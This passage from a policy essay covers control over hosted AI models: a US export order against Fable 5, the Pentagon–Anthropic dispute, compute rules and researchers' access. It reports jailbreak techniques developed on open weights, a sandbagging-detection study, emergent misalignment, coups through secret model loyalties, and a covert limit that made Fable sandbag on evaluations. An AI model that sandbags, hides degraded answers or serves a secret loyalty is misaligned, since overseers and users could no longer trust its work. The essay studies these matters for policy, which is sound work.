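| Specific injunction: change a product already in use | The Texas order against EchoStar's video recorders | The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 |
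| Surveillance: make the product report on its user | An in-car assistance system that the FBI used as a listening device | A 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations |

The Texas order covered millions of recorders, all but 192,708 of those affected. It was on hold when Zittrain wrote, so nobody had yet lost one. The FBI secretly had a carmaker switch on a car's microphones remotely, and the public learned of it only because the company objected. The order against OpenAI came from a New York Times copyright suit, applied for about four months, and covered the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case.

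Zittrain also predicted that makers of electronic books would be able to edit or remove them after the sale. In July 2009, a year after his book came out, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller did not hold the American rights. Amazon refunded the price and later apologised. A student who had lost his notes sued, and in the settlement Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in certain cases. One exception was an order from a court or regulator, so the settlement did not stop officials from using Amazon's control over the devices.

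Such enforcement also needs very few people, which worried Zittrain. A raid takes police officers, and many rules work only if landlords, banks or employers cooperate. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a newspaper. In June 2026 the US government needed only one company to comply, and Fable 5 became unavailable worldwide.

Zittrain conceded that easy recall has an advantage, because it allows courts to let something circulate while they decide whether it is lawful. Similarly, officials who can withdraw a hosted model later have less reason to demand proof of safety before its release. That is a good argument for accepting the switch, provided somebody can check how officials use it.

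### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether an AI company may stop its government from using a model for certain purposes. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do.

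On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. The formal label followed on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

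Hegseth reasonably argued that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help it switch.

The Pentagon also had a leading closed model without a tether, which ordinary customers lack. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its special version, Claude Gov, and had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions. Officials first justified the label by claiming that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed systems, then backed away from that.

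Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon's two letters relied on different procurement laws, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. In the California case, the judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after the ban and was still discussing the use of Mythos, which did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

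The appeal court in Washington, which heard the other case, refused in April to suspend the label. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

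The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier with no access to a deployed model can still shape the next version. But any AI company can do that, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. Under the Washington court's reasoning, a company's stated principles can become evidence that it is a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned of the uncertainty this creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

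Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

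Misuse played no part in this dispute. The public kept its access to Claude throughout, but other AI companies learned what they could lose by refusing the Pentagon.

### Legal limits on withdrawing a model

A company that wants to fight an order like the one against Fable 5 has a weak legal position. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so the company would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The California ruling helps a little, because the judge held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the label. But she also found that the government had shown no urgency in that case, whereas in June officials would certainly have claimed that the matter was urgent.

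Free speech is another possible limit. In a 2000 case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Programmers write source code partly to communicate with each other, but nobody reads billions of model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

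Companies can't easily tell what the government expects of them either. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing new models and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had already sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

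The framework is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the June order had turned it into licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reached much the same conclusion. An article in Just Security made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary system can't bind a developer who refuses to take part. Both complaints are fair, because a company can't really refuse if it depends on the government's goodwill, but can ignore the framework if it doesn't care about that goodwill.

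Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

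If the court requirement had been in place in June, officials would have had to defend their reading of Amazon's report before a judge, who could have asked for the missing test on difficult code. They would probably have lost, because flaws that weaker models could also find are poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

The word "imminent" is the draft's main weakness. It suits a hosted model, which the provider can still withdraw when the danger becomes clear, but not open weights, which nobody can recall. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon in two years could pass the test on the day of its release. A lower standard of proof for open weights would make more sense, though it would place a heavier burden on open developers. Anthropic doesn't publish its leading models' weights, so its draft gives the most protection to products like its own.

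### Control over rented computing power

Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. American export rules long focused on where advanced chips went, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in an overseas data centre. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

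The government therefore now controls some chips by who uses them remotely as well as by where they are. A data-centre owner in another country has to know its customers well enough to tell whether it needs a licence, and may find it simpler to turn Chinese customers away than to apply for one.

Losing access to computing power mainly affects developers, because training a leading model takes far more of it than one business needs to run the model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to at least a year if it lost this access entirely.

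A government that can make data centres check for Chinese customers could also make them check for blacklisted people or unapproved models. Only people who own their hardware would avoid these checks, and few own enough to run Kimi K3.

### Concentration of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took Zittrain's worry about needing fewer people much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent. A leader might openly build systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people might have sole use of systems far better than any others at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

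The last danger is the most relevant to restricted access. Restrictions that keep a model from criminals also keep it from journalists, courts and rival parties, who may need comparable tools to notice or resist an abuse of power. Davidson and colleagues wanted developers to share strong abilities with several independent bodies, and wanted independent auditors to look for secret loyalties.

The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a ruler needs, and current models are not. Publishing weights would not necessarily solve the problem, because a group with a million chips can run far more copies of an open model than opponents with fewer chips can. Still, the uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, would do the most to reduce a government's dependence on human cooperation.

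Rules about public release do little to control how unreleased models are used. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was not available to customers. Just Security pointed out that the June executive order does not require a release when the 30-day review ends. The government and a developer could agree to keep a model among themselves and a few "trusted partners" indefinitely.

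Commercial concentration is easier to measure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) estimates that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models and would gain if customers worried about this concentration. With a market share that large, an order to the three companies would reach most American businesses that build on AI, though market share isn't itself political power.

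### Countries that depend on foreign models

Foreign users of American models had no vote and no practical way to appeal when Fable 5 went offline. Lawfare argued that the shutdown caused a loss of trust that reversing it would not easily repair. Sakana, a Japanese competitor, took advantage by advertising a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers abroad to consider open weights.

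Most of the best open weights are Chinese, however, so using them can replace one dependence with another. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what would happen to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without another's permission, if China stopped publishing them. Beijing had just announced draft export controls that suggested it might. CNAS (2026) noted that in earlier talks with Chinese developers, officials had considered options as drastic as barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a middle course in which China releases basic models freely, reviews the strongest and keeps the most sensitive within the country.

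A country that has already downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, while it looks for another supplier. Fable's foreign customers had much less protection. Chatham House, a British think tank, therefore considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, though still a possible source of dependence.

A country needs more than a model's weights to use it. A Lawfare article compared the weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter African telephone networks. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over it. If a free model works best with one country's chips, cloud services and engineers, its users may find it just as hard to switch to another.

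### Whether a few providers are easier to govern

The reply to these worries is that somebody has to be answerable for misuse, and a company can be. A regulator can inspect OpenAI's records and fine it, but can't do that to thousands of strangers running an open model on their own machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* acknowledges this drawback, though it describes open weights as the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user.

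Large companies can also resist a government better than individuals can. Anthropic had the money and lawyers to take the Pentagon to court and win one of its cases. The carmaker that objected to the FBI's eavesdropping protected drivers who were unaware they needed it. An independent researcher who lost access because of a secret order might never find out why.

But users can't count on companies to resist government demands. OpenAI complained about the government's list of approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol but still accepted it, and Apple removed ICEBlock on request. Companies resist when their own interests or principles are at stake, and these may differ from their users'. Having only a few providers also doesn't guarantee that regulators will act, as the slow response to Grok showed.

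Having few providers also makes control easier for governments, whatever their aims. Zittrain cited Skype's partner in China, which agreed to filter terms such as "Dalai Lama" from text messages. The reply is therefore most convincing for severe dangers that almost every government wants to prevent, such as biological weapons, and in countries where courts can overrule officials. It is a weak general reason to prefer hosted models, because whoever won the next election would inherit the same controls.

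### Remedies

Courts could check shutdowns while still letting officials act quickly in an emergency. A law could let the government suspend a model at once but make the order lapse unless a judge extended it. American courts already do this in private disputes, where a temporary restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days. Under that rule, the Fable order would have come before a judge by 26 June, four days before the government lifted it. Customers would have regained access slightly sooner at best. More importantly, officials would have had to present their evidence, and the next company would have known what standard it had to meet.

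Users also need notice of shutdowns and smaller changes. Providers could promise to keep an old model running for a fixed period unless a court or a serious danger prevented it. They could also promise never to secretly worsen answers, which would rule out the tactic the security agencies recommended against distillers.

In *Strategies for a Generative Future*, Zittrain (2008) proposed that online services should have to state whether customers can take their data with them, and that the law should sometimes guarantee it. For AI customers, this would cover conversations, stored documents and fine-tuning examples, but not the fine-tuned model, whose weights mostly belong to the provider. A business could then switch providers in days instead of months, though it would still have to test whether its prompts worked as well on the new model. This is probably the cheapest remedy, and it would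 help in ordinary commercial disputes as well as in shutdowns.

A duty to serve would go further and forbid providers from turning away customers without a good reason. Telephone companies have long had such duties, and the EU's forced opening of Apple's app store rests on a similar idea. Zittrain noted that a 1992 American law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations had done little for innovation. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as a good reason. A provider could describe almost any refusal as a safety measure, but a duty to serve every lawful purpose is what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. A narrower rule against refusing customers merely because they compete with the provider would avoid that problem and address the least defensible part of the current terms.

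Public computers could run large open models for hospitals and small firms that can't afford the hardware. The European Union's "AI factories" already offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers, and a similar service could host these models. It would protect users from a company's change of terms, but a government that owned the machines could decide who used them. Several countries could share the machines so that none could shut them down alone. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a broader version, a "third stack" built on open models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. This stack would work only if enough middle-sized countries agreed on common standards and bought together.

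## Independent research under restricted access

Researchers who look for faults in a product often have to do things its maker forbids, such as getting an AI model to write what it is supposed to refuse. A provider's promise to keep serving ordinary customers wouldn't protect these researchers. Security researchers had the same problem with the iPhone. Apple sued a company that helped them, then offered an alternative on its own terms.

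### Apple, Corellium and the loaned iPhones

Corellium, a Florida start-up, sold virtual iPhones, which ran Apple's operating system on a server. A researcher could freeze a virtual phone mid-task and inspect its memory, which an ordinary iPhone doesn't allow. Apple tried to buy the company in 2018, failed, and sued it for copyright infringement in August 2019. Apple complained that Corellium encouraged customers to sell the flaws they found to the highest bidder.

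In December 2020 a federal judge ruled that Corellium's copying was fair use, partly because the product served security research. An appeals court largely agreed in May 2023, the companies settled the remaining claims that December, and researchers kept the tool. Apple had also accused Corellium of breaking the technical locks on its software, but the companies settled that claim before trial, so no court decided whether breaking the locks was lawful.

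In July 2020, Apple began lending researchers iPhones with some protections removed. Applicants needed a record of finding security flaws. The loan lasted a year and could be renewed, the phone had to stay on the researcher's premises, and only people Apple had authorised could use it. Anyone who used the phone to find a flaw had to report it to Apple and keep quiet until a date Apple set. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of security researchers, said it could not take part under these terms because it normally publishes after 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

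Apple said in 2023 that researchers had found 130 serious flaws using iPhones it lent them, so vetted access did produce useful research. But the program excluded a team that used deadlines to make companies fix flaws.

### What each level of access allows

A customer of a hosted model can send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little for a serious audit, and they describe what deeper access would add.

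| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Search for inputs that produce bad answers | Does the model refuse a dangerous request? |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model was to answer differently | How close did it come to complying? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Has safety training removed an ability or only hidden it? |
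| Weights and activations | Examine and alter the model's internal calculations | What inside the model causes the failure? |
| Training records | Check the data, code and developer's own tests | Did the training data contain illegal images? |

Prompting can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every possible input. It also can't easily distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a request fails, the model may have refused it, or a classifier may have blocked it before it reached the model. And a developer who knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer them acceptably without fixing the underlying fault.

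Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model has to look for flattery in its answers, but one who can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates, can test whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that difference. This evidence is stronger but still fallible, since the test may have missed the information.

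Access to the weights also makes attacks more efficient, because a researcher can calculate which small changes to a prompt would do most to produce a forbidden answer instead of guessing at wordings. Open weights help people test closed models too. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for prompting, treating it as the minimum access every auditor should have because it shows how the actual product behaves, works on any type of model and carries less risk of leaks. Those are good reasons to start there, and Casper and colleagues don't dispute that prompting is useful. But prompting reveals little about what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

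Researchers also need the model to stay the same. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would retire Codex, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. After complaints, it let researchers apply to keep using it. These researchers, like those who built clusters from PlayStation 3 consoles, had relied on a product that its maker could withdraw. If a model can be downloaded, later teams can test exactly the same one.

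### Studies that needed more than prompts

Some of the most informative recent work on AI safety depended on changing a model. In 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a game to study "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to find out which. Reading the models' answers didn't work, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Examining the models' internals was more promising. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example consistently restored their full performance, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it couldn't reliably tell them apart.

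The same year, Zora Che and colleagues tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and could undo even the best within 16 steps of further training. In 2026 Maiwald and colleagues needed the weights of protein models to show how easily someone could reverse the effects of filtering the models' training data. A company selling access to a hosted model has little reason to let outsiders run such experiments on it.

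Hosted fine-tuning is sometimes enough for outside researchers to discover a problem in a model. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary paid service to train GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found the same effect in open models. Others later traced much of it to a single pattern in the activations, but outsiders needed open weights to study the cause.

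*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Such access risks a leak, which would be permanent. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce that risk. A special interface could run an auditor's tests on the model without letting the auditor copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Or they could work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

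Working on site is expensive and suits a few large audits better than hundreds of small studies. An interface that reveals enough internal data may let someone reconstruct part of the model, as Carlini and colleagues did with token probabilities.

### The safe-harbor proposal

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards can lose even basic access to it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the policies generally banned the behaviour researchers most needed to test, such as jailbreaking. They knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. One of them, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or refunds, which cost him hundreds of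 dollars.

Much of their evidence about how researchers felt came from informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that this left out people deterred from doing such work at all, so the problem may be larger than it looks. They were also campaigning for a remedy that would benefit them. The suspensions and the companies' written terms are firmer evidence than the general complaints.

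Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith, reported flaws promptly and protected other users' privacy. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection for traditional security research, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end that discretion, since a company embarrassed by a finding is a poor judge of the researcher's good faith.

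A technical safe harbor is harder to run because criminals can also claim to be doing research. Under the proposal, universities or non-profit organisations would approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts. Alternatively, companies could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Appeals would exclude fewer people, but a researcher could still lose access for weeks in the middle of a study.

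### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also sought protection through a petition to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models from the ban on breaking technical locks. Jailbreaking phones already had a similar exemption. The Justice Department supported the idea, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the Copyright Office's advice, in the same round that renewed the phone exemption.

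The Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own services rather than from the law on technical locks. An exemption from that law would have left the companies' account bans, usage limits and contract terms in place.

That reasoning is hard to fault, and it shows that a right to tinker is worth much less when the product is hosted. A researcher with a legal right to jailbreak Claude would still need an account with Anthropic, whereas the owner of a jailbroken iPhone already has the phone. The exemption might still have removed one threat of a lawsuit, which matters to a university's lawyers even if no company ever sues.

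In March 2025 many of the researchers behind the safe-harbor proposal joined others in suggesting a shared system for reporting flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard form describing the fault, the affected version and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports about any serious flaw, including harmful or discriminatory answers as well as security holes. A central body would then pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same fault. One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but under separate company programmes the person who finds it may tell only one of them.

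### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the model's visible safeguards but not a hidden one that reduced its help with building leading AI models. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, a safety report published with the model.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, reproduces the limit's original wording. The limit covered work such as building systems that train large language models and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests under its own name, but less well. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, push the model's activations in a chosen direction or attach a small set of retrained weights. The company said it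 wanted to avoid speeding up rivals that might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several objections to the limit. Lambert called it "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, suggested that researchers using AI to study cancer would get worse help.

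Neyshabur's example probably overstated the reach of the limit. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the target was narrower than AI research in general. But that percentage was an average over all customers, and someone who worked on training systems all day could have encountered the limit repeatedly with no way to tell.

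The damage to independent testing would have been greater than the loss of Fable's help. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes critics' fear that academics could no longer measure the model properly. Suppose an evaluator, testing how far Fable could speed up AI development, had asked it to build a training system. Fable would have scored poorly, and the evaluator might have concluded that it lacked the ability. In effect, Anthropic would have made Fable sandbag on a test of a danger the company worried about. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the limit, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it through prompting alone.

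*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to refuse to help competitors, even for commercial reasons, but calls the policy's secrecy a serious mistake. That distinction seems right, because an open refusal denies a researcher the same help without corrupting the researcher's results.

Within about 48 hours, Anthropic agreed to make this limit visible, like Fable's other safeguards. The corrected edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes the new version and lists the changes to the text. It says the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

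Anthropic warned that the visible version might block harmless requests more often. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic kept it, so people building open models still couldn't get Fable's full help with restricted work.

### Bounties and researcher programmes

Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies should give outside evaluators free access and not retaliate for good-faith testing, but the companies still choose the evaluators.

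Most other offers to researchers are bounties. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, from 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as biological weapons, and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* repeated this in 2025 with an updated system. These bounties reward people for bypassing a particular safeguard, but not for asking whether the safeguard is worth the burden it places on honest users.

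In July 2026 Anthropic invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through a new programme on HackerOne, a site that handles reports of security flaws. It didn't announce payments or say when researchers could publish their findings. Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block ordinary bug-bounty work as "high-risk dual use", so researchers couldn't freely use Fable to look for flaws in other companies' software.

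OpenAI set stricter terms for a biology bounty in 2025. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions. Participants had to apply or be invited, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. It makes sense to keep secret any instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but other companies and the public have good reason to know when a safeguard has failed.

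The main laboratories also subsidise research. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $1,000 of free use for studies of responsible AI, Anthropic gave credits mainly for work on safety and alignment, and Google limited its academic programme to people at universities and research organisations. These grants help researchers who can't afford to pay, but they mostly cover access that any customer can buy, which doesn't include the model's internals.

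Vetted access for professionals serves another purpose, which is to let them use a model in their own work. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research. In September it described a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives vetted people and organisations Mythos 5.1 with some biology safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers work similarly. A biologist who joins can use the model to study proteins, but a computer scientist who wants to know why the model sometimes invents results needs a different kind of access.

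### Whether vetted access can replace open access

Vetted evaluators can sometimes learn more about a model than the public can by using a hosted version. Anthropic gives some of them versions without safety training, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, examined Mythos 5's capacity for AI research before release. Chosen evaluators also produce unfavourable findings. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable, and Anthropic reported this in its launch announcement. A few trusted testers with deep access are probably better at assessing the most dangerous abilities of the strongest closed models than thousands of people who can only send prompts.

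The weakness is that companies choose these testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says developers still decide what access outsiders get, and often limit it to prompting. It adds that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers, which makes their independence hard to judge. Longpre and colleagues heard that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that some applicants never received a reply. These accounts are hearsay, but a company can't easily disprove them when it has no duty to explain its rejections.

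Selection also affects which questions researchers ask. A programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks has no obvious place for someone studying whether a model treats job applicants unfairly. Few companies would invite an artist to show that their product copies films, and Southen's experience suggests how they might react to an artist who showed it anyway. Downloadable weights can also come with conditions that discourage awkward questions. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 let the company end the rights of anyone who used the model's output in a copyright lawsuit, although Meta couldn't switch off their copy.

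Training data is an even larger gap. Stanford researchers were able to find child abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't run the same check on a model whose developer keeps its data secret, and the developer has little to gain from letting them.

Some research questions go unasked because nobody has thought of them. Before Betley and colleagues published their result, they asked other researchers how surprising various possible findings would be, and those researchers rated the actual one highly surprising. A committee choosing among research proposals would have had little reason to fund a search for it, but the team needed only a paid account and permission to fine-tune. Zittrain's argument for generativity applies to research too, where the unplanned use is an experiment.

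Research on open models can't fully replace research on closed ones. Open models trail the best closed models by months, and a finding about Kimi K3 may not hold for Claude. Researchers also can't use them to study a hosted product's filters, account rules or hidden changes, which are often what the public most needs someone to check. It would help if universities or other independent bodies chose who gets access to closed models, as the University of Michigan has done for research on Meta's social media data. But a company could still exclude the universities most likely to approve its critics, so someone independent of the company would have to choose those bodies.
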